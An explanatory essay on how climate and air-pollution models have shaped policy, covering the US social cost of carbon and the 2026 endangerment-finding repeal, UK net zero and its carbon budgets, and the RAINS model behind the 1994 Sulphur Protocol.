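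Even that assumes regulators chose an option because it ranked first. An administration that wanted strict standards for other reasons would often have picked the same option. Hahn and Ritz also searched the rules for agencies' explanations of their choices. They found many, but none mentioned carbon dioxide or its social cost. The executive order on regulation does not require agencies to choose the option with the largest net benefit, and the Department of Energy must weigh seven statutory factors.

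The sample is also skewed toward the Department of Energy, which published enough detail on rejected options in all its rules, while EPA and the Department of Transportation did so in only a third of theirs. The estimate therefore mostly describes appliance standards, where less is at stake than in rules for cars or power stations. It could also be too low, because the published analyses don't show which options officials dropped or added beforehand.

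Hahn and Ritz suggest a political explanation for the pattern. The value let the White House appear to act on climate change, and Congress may have tolerated it because it changed so little. They expected it to matter more if the value rose or if agencies ran out of rules whose benefits exceeded their costs without it.

The social cost of carbon rose, and carbon's share of the benefits appears to have grown with it. In 2024 EPA issued new standards for cars and lighter trucks, which it expected to prevent 7.2 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055, with net benefits of about $2 trillion. At $140 a tonne, preventing those emissions would be worth about $1 trillion, ignoring the timing of the cuts. At the 2019 values it would have been worth between $7 billion and $58 billion. The Congressional Research Service says that those lower values "played a role" in several rules that weakened or repealed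 earlier ones, but a president who had promised the repeals might well have made them at any value.

### The order and the memorandum

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154. It disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates and told EPA to consider dropping the calculation from all federal decisions. According to the order, the social cost of carbon was logically deficient, politicised, poorly grounded in empirical science and without any foundation in legislation.

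The White House budget office followed on 5 May with Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, which told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it, and then to do the minimum. Even agencies that had to count emissions were not to put a money value on them unless the law required it, and Clark wrote that such cases would be "few to none". If an appeals court held that a statute required a money value, the agency was to ask the Justice Department about its options for not following that ruling elsewhere.

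Clark's main reason was that the uncertainties were too great. He listed eight, including future population, technology, the discount rate and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Several of these overlap with Pindyck's complaints, but Clark's remedy brings back the practice the appeals court rejected in 2008, because an agency that adds up costs and benefits in dollars counts anything without a dollar value as zero.

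### What the 2026 repeal would cost

EPA's decision to regulate greenhouse gases followed from a legal judgement, not from any of these values. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that they threaten public health and welfare and that motor vehicles contribute to the problem. This finding legally obliged EPA to set standards for new vehicles.

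In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. In a press release, EPA's *What They Are Saying* (2026), the agency announced that it was saving taxpayers "over $1.3 trillion". Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, reported that the costs more than wiped out those savings. Both statements draw on the same document, the impact analysis that EPA published with the rule under the title *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). It contains four scenarios, with these net results for 2027 to 2055:

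| Fuel prices | Fuel costs counted | Net result at 3% | Net result at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government forecast | Whole period | $180 billion cost | $89 billion saving |
| Low oil price | Whole period | $250 billion saving | $320 billion saving |
| Government forecast | First 2.5 years of each vehicle | $790 billion saving | $600 billion saving |
| Low oil price | First 2.5 years of each vehicle | $920 billion saving | $680 billion saving |

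The $1.3 trillion is the gross saving at a 3 per cent discount rate, mostly from cheaper vehicles. In the top row, extra spending on fuel, repairs and other items is $1.47 trillion, which leaves the net cost of $180 billion. At 7 per cent, the same scenario has a net saving, because buyers save on the vehicle at once and pay for the fuel over many years.

According to the Daily Herald, former EPA officials told Bloomberg News that the top row was closest to the agency's past practice, while an EPA spokeswoman warned against "cherry-picking" one scenario. The Niskanen Center's *EPA’s deregulatory claim doesn’t survive its own cost-benefit analysis* also treats the top row as the standard method. Resources' *Losing the Endangerment Finding* includes an independent estimate for cars and light trucks, which also found that higher fuel costs more than offset the savings on vehicles.

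EPA had an argument for counting only the first 2.5 years of fuel costs. Manufacturers say that buyers will pay for only two or three years of fuel savings, and perhaps buyers ignore the rest because efficient cars lack something else they want. Hahn and Ritz faced the same puzzle. But EPA presents its two treatments of fuel costs as outer bounds, acknowledges that 2.5 years is at the low end of the published estimates, and says that the explanations behind both treatments are probably partly true. A fair central estimate therefore lies between the first and third rows, or between the second and fourth if oil is cheap.

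All four scenarios leave out climate damage and the deaths and illness from soot and smog that EPA had counted in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) puts the additional emissions from the repeal at 8.3 billion tonnes. At a 3 per cent discount rate, carbon values of about $30, $95 and $111 a tonne would cancel the savings in the second, third and fourth rows respectively. These values are approximate because they ignore when the emissions occur. Three years earlier, EPA's lowest value for 2030 had been $140 a tonne. At the $1 to $8 a tonne used in 2019, no row would change sign.

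The value of carbon had not changed the sign of any of Hahn and Ritz's main results, but it could now have changed the sign of three or four results at once. That might not have changed the decision, because EPA based the repeal on its reading of the statute and went ahead even though one of its own scenarios showed a net loss.

### Too small to matter

EPA did use a climate model for one of its arguments in the rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). The agency argued that regulating vehicles was futile because it would have no material effect on the climate. To support this, it compared a mid-range path of world emissions with the same path minus all exhaust from new and existing American cars and trucks.

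EPA used a simplified climate model called FaIR to calculate the change in temperature and one called BRICK for sea level. Eliminating the exhaust would make the world 0.013 degrees cooler by 2050 and 0.037 degrees cooler by 2100, about 3 per cent of the warming expected between 2027 and 2100. The sea would be 1.4 centimetres lower in 2100. Because standards reduce emissions rather than eliminate them, EPA also halved the effects for 2100, to 0.019 degrees and 0.7 centimetres. It called all these amounts *de minimis*, too small to matter legally, and pointed out that scientists can measure the world's temperature in a given year only to within about 0.05 degrees.

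In the rule, EPA compares the effect "through 2100" with the limits of measurement but mistakenly cites 0.013 degrees, its figure for 2050. The correct figure, 0.037 degrees, is nearly three times as large but still below 0.05, so the comparison still holds.

A bigger difficulty is that an effect too small to measure can still be expensive. EPA notes that the National Academies endorsed FaIR in a 2017 report on how to estimate the social cost of carbon, and that scientists developed BRICK in response to a recommendation in the same report. EPA thus completed the first half of the social cost calculation, from emissions to warming, but did not convert the warming into money. Under the simplified DICE equation used above, at the 2.7 degrees of warming that EPA projects for 2100, a further 0.037 degrees would cost about 0.05 per cent of world output a year, or roughly $50 billion in today's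 economy. Pindyck's doubts apply to this figure too, but they are no reason to think the true cost is negligible.

EPA argues that the statutory test is whether emissions contribute to a danger, and that they don't if removing them would leave the danger materially unchanged. In 2009 it had reasoned that vehicles did contribute, with about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, because a problem with so many sources required each contributor to do its part. The model cannot be used to decide which reading of "contribute" is correct.

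The modelling also seems unlikely to have influenced the outcome. EPA had already proposed the futility argument in 2025 and ran these calculations after the public had commented on the proposal. The agency treats futility as one of several independent grounds, any of which it believes would sustain the repeal.

### The case in court

Opponents filed the first challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, the day the rule was published, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the repeal. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but put off scheduling the main arguments. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups sued again in June over the procedure EPA had followed.

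Challengers to the rule have attacked the late modelling. On 29 July about twenty states, along with cities and environmental groups, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) quotes their objection that, between the proposal and the final rule, EPA had replaced its futility analysis with one built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". By mid-August the court had not ruled on the pending motions or set a timetable for the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026).

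A separate Supreme Court case, in which Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damages from climate change, may affect the outcome. The Court scheduled argument for 5 October. The Justice Department sided with the companies, arguing that the Clean Air Act makes EPA the country's primary regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026) points out in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that this argument is hard to reconcile with EPA's position that the act gives it no power to regulate those gases because of their effect on the climate. EPA's planned repeal of the carbon limits on power plants would probably rest on that position. When the article appeared, the White House had been reviewing the planned repeal since May.

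## Climate models and national emissions targets

Most of the models that governments consult when they set emissions targets don't estimate the damage that warming does, unlike DICE, FUND and PAGE, the models behind the American carbon value. Instead, the analyst starts from a limit on warming, such as 2 degrees, and the model computes the cheapest way to stay within it. Results from these models contributed to Britain's decision to make net zero by 2050 a legal duty, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as the country still emits.

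### The best temperature, according to DICE

A model that puts a monetary value on climate damage can also compute an optimal level of warming, the point at which a further cut in emissions would cost as much as the damage it avoids. William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this kind of modelling, used the DICE model to calculate an optimum of about 3.5 degrees above pre-industrial temperatures in 2100. On that path, the world would not fully phase out fossil fuels until the next century. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to try to limit it to 1.5.

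Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, kept the structure of DICE and changed its inputs. Newer climate equations lowered the model's optimal warming to just below 3 degrees. It fell to 2.2 degrees when they used a more recent survey of damage estimates, which puts the loss at 3 degrees of warming at 6.7 per cent of world output instead of 2.1. They then used 173 experts' answers on how to weigh future people's welfare. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the median answers imply a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent under Nordhaus's choices.

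| Version of DICE | Nordhaus's discounting | Median of 173 runs | One run with median answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |
| Newer climate science and damage estimates | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Also lower emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |

Nordhaus's optimum falls by 1.3 degrees even with the discount rate unchanged, so the dispute is about more than ethics. The bottom row is weaker evidence because its path for methane and other gases comes from a model run designed to meet a strict climate goal, so Hänsel and colleagues assume part of the policy they are testing. Still, defensible changes can move the optimum from 3.5 degrees to 1.5, a range that could support almost any limit governments have discussed.

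### Where the limits came from

European Union governments adopted the 2-degree goal in 1996, according to DECC (2010), Britain's energy and climate department at the time. They were responding to scientists' warnings about dangerous warming, and they had to judge for themselves how much danger to accept. Small island states later pressed for 1.5 degrees because some of them could lose their land to rising seas. The Paris Agreement included both figures, neither of which governments got from DICE.

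DICE had no visible effect on the temperature limit by the counterfactual test. Its best-known results were well above 2 degrees, but governments kept the 2-degree limit and then added a lower figure.

Target-based models didn't produce the temperature limit either, because an analyst has to enter one before running them. *Anticipating futures through models* (van Beek, Hajer and colleagues, 2020) uses documents and interviews to trace the role of integrated assessment models in climate policy from 1970 to 2015. It identifies five phases. The models played a different role between scientists and policymakers in each phase, and modellers kept adapting their scenarios as policy changed. The 1.5-degree limit fits that account, since governments adopted it in Paris and only then asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, what it would take to meet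 it.

### How a limit becomes a date

Carbon dioxide lasts so long in the air that warming depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. A limit on warming is therefore roughly a limit on that total. Suppose, in round figures, that the world can emit another 600 billion tonnes and now emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they average 20 billion a year and the allowance lasts 30 years. Emissions that start falling in 2020 would then have to reach zero by 2050. If a higher warming limit allowed 1,200 billion tonnes, they could reach zero as late as 2080.

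Target-based models replace the straight line with a detailed plan. The modeller enters the cost and performance of power stations, vehicles, steelworks, farms and forests, and forecasts of population and income. The computer searches for the mix of technologies that stays within the limit at the lowest total discounted cost over the century. The output includes emissions in each year, how much of each technology the world would need, and the cost of the last and most expensive tonne cut.

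For its 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming, the IPCC collected pathways from many such models. The briefing *Limiting Global Warming to 1.5C* summarises them as showing that world carbon dioxide emissions would probably have to halve by around 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 to meet that limit. This changed what governments could promise, because a parliament can put a date for its own country's emissions into law, whereas no country can meet a temperature limit alone.

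### Paying later with carbon removal

The same briefing adds that people would probably have to remove carbon dioxide from the air on an unprecedented scale. They could plant forests, burn crops for energy and bury the resulting gas, or filter the air with machines. Hänsel and colleagues report that, in the IPCC's pathways that end the century at 1.5 degrees, the median net removal in 2100 is 12 billion tonnes a year. That is nearly a third of what the world now emits.

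Models include removal on this scale partly because they discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, spending $300 to remove a tonne in 2080 counts as $16 in 2020, so a program that minimises cost will select it over a cut that costs $50 in 2020. Removal also allows emissions to reach zero later. If people in the example above later remove 200 billion tonnes, the world can emit 800 billion first, and the date for zero moves from 2050 to 2060.

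Climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *Science* in 2016 that relying on future technologies to remove carbon dioxide from the air was a gamble with other people's future. If the technologies fail, later generations will live with warming that earlier cuts would have prevented. But a government with a weak plan for the next decade can cite a modelled pathway in which that plan is compatible with limiting warming to 2°C.

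Modellers reply that a pathway shows what would meet a temperature limit under stated assumptions, and is neither a forecast nor advice. They also point out that governments chose strict limits while emissions were still rising, which left little room for further emissions. Many models cannot produce a 1.5-degree pathway if the analyst excludes carbon removal. Modellers have also published pathways that need much less removal because they are based on people using less energy and eating less meat.

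The reply is right about what a pathway means, but it doesn't resolve the worry about how officials read one. They can easily remember the phrase "still feasible" and forget the 12 billion tonnes. In *Transformative pathways*, Braunreiter, van Beek and colleagues want modellers to explore more kinds of low-carbon future, which would at least make the reliance on removal look like a choice. It is much harder to say whether governments would have cut emissions faster if the models had left removal out. Some might have concluded that 1.5 degrees was hopeless and done less.

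### Britain stops pricing damage

In December 2007 the British government told its departments to value a tonne of carbon dioxide at £25.50, rising by 2 per cent a year above inflation. The figure was an estimate, made with the PAGE model, of the damage from emissions. Eighteen months later the government dropped the figure, for reasons set out in DECC's *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009).

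The main reason was uncertainty, as published estimates ran from zero to more than £1,000 per tonne of carbon (about £270 per tonne of carbon dioxide). The calculation was also circular, because the damage from one more tonne depends on how much gas the world goes on to emit, and the best amount to emit depends on the damage. To get around this, officials had assumed that greenhouse gases would level off at 550 parts per million. The 2009 paper cites an estimate that this level has an 82 per cent chance of bringing more than 2 degrees of warming, so officials had calculated the value for a world that would probably miss the European goal.

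The replacement was a "target-consistent" value. Analysts list the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and go down the list until the cuts add up to the legal target. The cost per tonne of the last measure they need becomes the value of a tonne of emissions. If insulation, efficient boilers and other measures costing up to £60 a tonne are enough, the value is £60, which was the new figure for 2020 for most emissions outside the European trading scheme, in which firms buy and sell permits. For emissions inside the scheme, the figure was £25, the expected price of a permit. The old method would have given about £33 for both. For 2050, the new value was £200, compared with about £60 under the old method.

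Three economists reviewed the plan to derive carbon values from emissions targets instead of damage estimates. Watkiss (2009), in *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, thought it reasonable because the government had not based its targets on damage estimates and might miss or overshoot those targets if it kept using the estimates for individual policies. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, agreed that the approach was correct for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but thought damage still mattered for other questions. Hamilton (2009), in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal*, objected that the result was closer to a financial analysis than an economic one; a value derived from a target cannot show whether the target is worth meeting.

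### From 80 per cent to net zero

The Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to five, required Britain to cut emissions to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050. The Climate Change Committee, a panel of independent experts that advises the government under the act, had recommended the 80 per cent target.

According to DECC, the committee began with two judgements about risk. The central estimate of warming in 2100 should be as close as possible to 2 degrees, and the chance of 4 degrees should be below 1 per cent, because the consequences might be catastrophic and nobody could value them properly. The committee then used climate modelling to find world emissions paths that met these conditions. If emissions peaked in 2016 and then fell by 3 to 4 per cent a year, the chance of staying below 2 degrees was 37 to 44 per cent. If they peaked in 2028 and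 fell by 3 per cent a year, the chance was 17 per cent. The committee worked out Britain's share from the acceptable paths. It had used the modelling to turn its own judgement of tolerable risk into a percentage.

In October 2018, the month the IPCC published its report, the government asked the committee whether to go further. In May 2019, the committee recommended that Britain reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, including its share of international flights and shipping and without buying credits from abroad (Carbon Brief's *In-depth* (2019) gives a full account). Parliament changed the law in June.

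Physics World reported that the IPCC's pathways had carbon dioxide reaching net zero around mid-century, but the other gases only around 2070. Britain's 2050 date for all gases was therefore earlier than the world's, so it does not follow from the pathways alone. Protesters wanted a much earlier date. The committee had built scenarios for each sector of the British economy, and LSE quotes its conclusion that "for most sectors 2050 currently appears to be the earliest credible date", although electricity could reach net zero by 2045. If the scenarios had pointed to 2045 or 2060 for most sectors, the committee would probably have recommended a different date, and the government was following its advice. There is therefore a good case that the modelling was used instrumentally in setting the date.

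### Seven carbon budgets

The act also makes the government set a "carbon budget", a legal limit on emissions over five years, twelve years before each period begins. These are the limits according to the UK government's *Carbon Budgets*:

| Period | Limit (million tonnes) | Goal for 2050 at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 80% cut | Met, 36 million below |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 80% cut | Met, 384 million below |
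| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 80% cut | Met, 391 million below |
| 2023–27 | 1,950 | 80% cut | In progress |
| 2028–32 | 1,725 | 80% cut | |
| 2033–37 | 965 | Net zero | |
| 2038–42 | 535 | Net zero | |

The limit falls by 44 per cent from the fifth budget to the sixth, even though the sixth was the first to count international flights and shipping. Most of the drop reflects the change of goal in 2019.

*Q&A* (Evans, 2026) points out that ministers may reject the committee's advice on a budget if they explain why, but none has done so. This may be because the advice is persuasive, or because the committee has a good sense of what ministers will accept. The budgets also have some force in court. The High Court has ruled against two earlier government plans for meeting them.

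Target-based models also influenced the seventh carbon budget through the official carbon value, which now comes mainly from what the IPCC's 1.5-degree pathways imply about the cost of cutting emissions by a tonne in 2040. The Climate Change Committee's *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) gives the value as £281 a tonne for 2025 and £409 for 2050, with a range of 50 per cent either way. The committee generally left measures that cost more than this out of the plan behind its advice. A lower estimate from the global models would have excluded some technologies from the British plan, but it would have had less effect on the end point, because the plan had to reach net zero by 2050 in any case.

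Hamilton's objection applies to the government's own assessment of the budget. Evans reports a net benefit of £865 billion over 25 years, compared with abandoning net zero. The largest item is £1,495 billion for avoided climate damage. But Treasury guidance values each avoided tonne at the cost of meeting climate targets, so the government is measuring the target's benefit by its cost. Without that item, the budget has a net cost of £630 billion. It breaks even if an avoided tonne is worth 42 per cent of the official value, or about £170 in 2050. The committee cites damage-based estimates for that year from £72 to £945. Whether the budget has a net benefit therefore still depends on damage estimates, which Britain set aside in 2009.

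The committee estimates the net cost, before counting any climate benefit, at 0.2 per cent of national income a year, compared with the government's 1.2 per cent. It found benefits of at least 1.8 times costs in every variation it tried, including one with a lower, damage-based carbon value that Canada recommends. The government expects technology to get cheaper more slowly. It also plans for less change in diets and flying, and makes up the difference with more carbon removal, which is expensive. This looks like a small example of what critics of removal had feared, since it lets ministers meet the target on paper without asking voters to eat less meat.

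Miliband (2026), then the energy secretary, put the committee's figure of 535 million tonnes before Parliament on 2 June, and it became law later that month. The Conservatives and Reform UK voted against it (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*, 2026) and have promised to abandon the 2050 goal. The government's existing plans would cut emissions by about 84 per cent by 2040, but the budget requires 87 per cent. In October, campaigners told ministers in a letter that pending decisions on the Rosebank oil field, Heathrow airport, electric cars and funding for heat pumps could together break the carbon budgets (BusinessGreen, *'Climate climbdown'*, 2026).

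## The acid rain model behind the 1994 Sulphur Protocol

European governments negotiating over acid rain in the early 1990s had a model, RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), that calculated each country's share of the emission cuts. Climate modellers, by contrast, gave governments a global date for net zero, and each country still had to work out its own share. RAINS came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, Austria. In June 1994, governments signed a protocol in Oslo that set a ceiling on each country's sulphur emissions, with a RAINS scenario as the starting point.

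Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia dissolve in clouds. By the 1980s fish had disappeared from thousands of lakes, and conifers in the Black Forest were turning yellow. Europe's prevailing wind blows from the south-west, so much of the pollution fell on northern soils that neutralised acid poorly. In 1985, 21 countries each agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did so without an integrated model.

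### From a chimney to a lake

RAINS starts with each country's forecast of its energy use. It multiplies the amount of each fuel by its sulphur content and subtracts whatever scrubbers and other controls remove. By 1998 it distinguished 22 fuel types in six sectors, according to the UN commission that hosts the talks (UNECE, 1998). It ranks each country's options for cutting sulphur from cheapest to most expensive.

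The next step is to calculate where the wind carries the pollution. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* describes the source-receptor matrix, a table showing how much of each country's pollution lands where. RAINS divides Europe into grid squares and adds up the pollution that lands on each one.

It then compares this deposition with the critical load, the most sulphur that an ecosystem can take each year without significant long-term harm. Critical loads are high on limestone soils, which neutralise acid, and low on granite soils. A map in the United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) gives one value for each square, low enough to protect all but the most sensitive 5 per cent of its ecosystems.

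Finally, the user chooses a target for each square, and the computer finds the cheapest set of national cuts that meets all the targets. Let Eᵢ be the emissions of country i, Cᵢ(Eᵢ) its cost of cutting emissions to that level, and tᵢⱼ the share of its emissions that lands on square j. Let bⱼ be the deposition on square j from other sources and Dⱼ the target for that square. The computer minimises ΣCᵢ(Eᵢ) subject to Σtᵢⱼ Eᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every square. *Acidification in Europe*, an early description of the model by Alcamo, Amann and colleagues, reports that it ran on a personal computer. Unlike DICE, the model put no money value on damage such as dead lakes, so nobody had to agree on one.

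### Two countries and one lake district

Suppose countries A and B each emit a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The wind drops 10 per cent of A's emissions and 5 per cent of B's on a district of sensitive lakes, which therefore receives 150,000 tonnes. Its critical load is 60,000 tonnes, so the gap is 90,000. The governments decide to close 60 per cent of the gap, which means reducing deposition by 54,000 tonnes.

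A can cut its first 500,000 tonnes of sulphur emissions for $300 a tonne, and further cuts cost $1,500 a tonne. B can cut at $400 a tonne. Keeping one tonne of sulphur out of the lakes takes a ten-tonne cut from A or a twenty-tonne cut from B. That costs $3,000 with A's cheaper cuts, $8,000 with B's, and $15,000 with A's more expensive ones. The cheapest plan therefore uses A's cheaper cuts first, then B's.

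| Plan | A's cut | B's cut | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 36% | 36% | $108 million | $144 million | $252 million |
| Cheapest | 50% | 8% | $150 million | $32 million | $182 million |

Both plans benefit the lakes equally, and the second costs $70 million less in total. But under the second plan A pays $42 million more than it would under equal cuts, and if the lakes are in B, A's voters may ask why they should pay more. B could compensate A and still save money, but the model does not include such a payment.

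### How negotiators came to use it

Negotiators first planned to follow the 1985 agreement with a uniform cut of 60 per cent. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, recount that sample calculations slowly persuaded the negotiators to adopt targeted cuts that differed by country. Their reluctance was reasonable, since a uniform cut looks fair and unequal cuts can put a country's industry at a disadvantage.

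In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA for a range of scenarios, and a task force discussed eleven of them that June. Under one scenario, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30 per cent in 1990 to 7 per cent. According to Hordijk and Amann, this scenario became the basis of the protocol "with minor alterations" and cost several billion euros a year less than the uniform cut.

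The protocol's long-term aim is to bring deposition below critical loads "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs". For the nearer term, it refers to closing at least 60 per cent of the gap between 1990 deposition and critical loads. (This differs from the uniform 60 per cent cut in emissions. In the example above, closing 60 per cent of the gap took equal emission cuts of only 36 per cent.) RAINS could calculate the cheapest way to close 50 or 60 per cent of the gap, but choosing between those targets was a political decision.

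### The ceilings that governments accepted

"Minor alterations" may be generous. Under the protocol's rules for reviews, any country whose ceiling does not match its "calculated and internationally optimized" allocation for the 60 per cent goal must "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". Governments would hardly have needed that clause if everyone had accepted the model's figure. The annex doesn't print the model's allocations beside the ceilings, so it shows what countries accepted but not how far each fell short. These are some of the entries in *Protocol on Further Reduction of Sulphur Emissions* (1994), in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide, with the last column calculated from them:

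| Country | 1980 | 1990 | Ceiling for 2000 | Cut from 1980 | Change from 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 397 | 90 | 78 | 80% | −13% |
| Sweden | 507 | 130 | 100 | 80% | −23% |
| Germany | 7,494 | 5,803 | 1,300 | 83% | −78% |
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 3,780 | 2,449 | 50% | −35% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 3,210 | 2,583 | 37% | −20% |
| Spain | 3,319 | 2,316 | 2,143 | 35% | −7% |
| Russia (European part) | 7,161 | 4,460 | 4,440 | 38% | Under −1% |
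| Greece | 400 | 510 | 595 | 0% | +17% |

National cuts ranged from zero to 83 per cent, and much of this variation fits the model's logic. Greek sulphur does little harm to Scandinavian lakes, so a higher ceiling for Greece need not mean that negotiators overrode the model for political reasons.

Other features look like bargaining. Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden all accepted cuts of 80 per cent, and a cost-minimising model would be unlikely to produce the same round number for four countries. Britain got until 2010 to reach 80 per cent, with interim targets of 50 and 70 per cent, and Poland got until 2010 to reach 66 per cent. The protocol also kept some uniform rules, including minimum emission standards that all its European members had to apply to large new combustion plants, whether or not the sulphur would land on fragile ecosystems.

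### Why governments trusted it

Most explanations of the model's success come from people who worked on it. Hordijk led the project at IIASA in the 1980s, and Amann took over the modelling in 1991. Both also co-wrote an earlier account of the case, *Using computer models in international negotiations* (Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann, 1999). They know the negotiations better than most, but they have an interest in the model's reputation.

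Their first reason is that the model came from IIASA. Scientific organisations in both East and West funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries, so governments had less reason to suspect that a rival had influenced the results. In July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall fell, the Dutch and Polish environment ministers jointly signed an opening text in *The RAINS Model of Acidification*.

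Another is that governments could check the data. IIASA reviewed each country's inputs with its national experts and made the information freely available. This mattered because a country could gain by supplying bad figures. If A in the example had reported only 200,000 tonnes of cheap cuts instead of 500,000, the model would have lowered A's share from 50 to 20 per cent and raised B's from 8 to 68, giving B a strong reason to check A's figures. Governments could also compare RAINS with two other models, ASAM and CASM, which Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, lists among the main ones used in international negotiations.

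Hordijk (1995), in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, distinguishes the model as a tool from the assessment process around it. IIASA began work on the model, RAINS, in 1983, eleven years before the protocol. According to Hordijk and Amann, negotiators could learn to use RAINS in a few hours and then get answers within minutes. They could therefore try out a proposal before committing to it, and scientists learned which results a government could accept.

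The negotiators had also set the question themselves. The technical part of RAINS includes some value judgements, although Hordijk and Amann write that the model contains the science and "leaves the politics to the politicians". One is the choice to protect 95 per cent of the ecosystems in a square, instead of 99 or 80. The size of the squares is also partly a value judgement, because averaging over a large area can hide a small bog that gets far too much acid. Oxley and colleagues, in *Spatialities & temporalities of metrics in integrated assessment models*, warn that the apparent damage can change greatly with the spatial resolution.

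It is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most, as they were all present at once.

### Emissions were falling anyway

A sceptic could say that the governments merely promised what was already happening. The treaty gives 1980 and 1990 emissions for 24 European countries. Together they emitted about 42 million tonnes in 1980 and 29 million in 1990, and their ceilings for 2000 add up to 20 million. So 58 per cent of the promised reduction had taken place by 1990, four years before the signing.

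Germany accounted for nearly half of the remainder. It had just absorbed East Germany, whose old lignite plants it would probably have closed or cleaned up in any case. According to the treaty's technical annex, gas was already replacing coal and oil at some plants in many countries. Much of the total reduction would therefore have happened without RAINS, which must have made the protocol easier to sign.

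The trend explains much less about how governments divided the cuts. Austria, Denmark, France, Norway and Sweden had already reduced their emissions by 60 per cent or more by 1990, so the uniform plan would have required nothing further of them. It would also have required large cuts from Spain, Portugal and Greece, even though cuts there would have done less for the most fragile soils. The protocol instead required further cuts from the first group and relatively little from the second. If the critical load map had shown the fragile soils in the south, the ceilings would probably have been different, which makes this a fairly strong case of instrumental use. However, the countries that accepted the deepest cuts were mostly rich as well as close to the damage, and might have accepted them without a model.

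### From lakes to lungs

The protocol took effect in August 1998, and the United Nations now lists 29 parties. By then governments were negotiating over several pollutants at once. Nitrogen oxides acidify soil, over-fertilise it and help to form ozone, so the cheapest cut for one problem depends on what a country does about the others. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 set national ceilings for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, again using RAINS calculations. Oxley and colleagues say integrated assessment models also contributed to the European Union's national emission ceilings of 2001. Britain's environment ministry helped to pay for *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*, an uncertainty analysis of RAINS by Suutari, Amann and colleagues.

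Attention then moved to fine particles, which shorten lives. The European Commission based its 2005 air pollution strategy on RAINS, which projected that the planned cuts would add an average of three months to life expectancy. In 2006 IIASA extended the model to greenhouse gases and renamed it GAINS. Governments used GAINS when they revised the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012, and the revision came into force in October 2019, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*.

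### The revision under way in 2026

Governments decided in December 2023 to revise the Gothenburg Protocol again. The framework they agreed two years later aims to halve the harm to health and ecosystems between 2015 and 2040, according to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*. Countries that want to base their commitments on the GAINS model prefer a main scenario built on the cheapest cuts for the region as a whole.

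That scenario assumes a "static" population, with no growth or ageing. Old people are more likely to die from polluted air, so the assumption makes the target easier to meet. Suppose pollution kills 100 people a year in a town and the goal is 50 deaths. If ageing alone would raise the toll to 125, pollution has to fall by 60 per cent to reach the goal, rather than the 50 per cent needed with a static population. AirClim, an environmental group, expects the static version to add only modest commitments for the European Union.

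Governments are still arguing over the inputs. Spranger (2026), in *Revision of the Gothenburg Protocol*, reports that the convention's governing body paused preparations for negotiating the cuts so that countries could check the baseline forecast with the modellers. They found, for example, that the Dutch forecast assumes farmers will keep fewer animals, while the GAINS forecast does not, according to the *Chairs report* (2026) from TFIAM, the convention's modelling task force. IIASA cannot simply correct this, because other teams produce the energy and farming projections.

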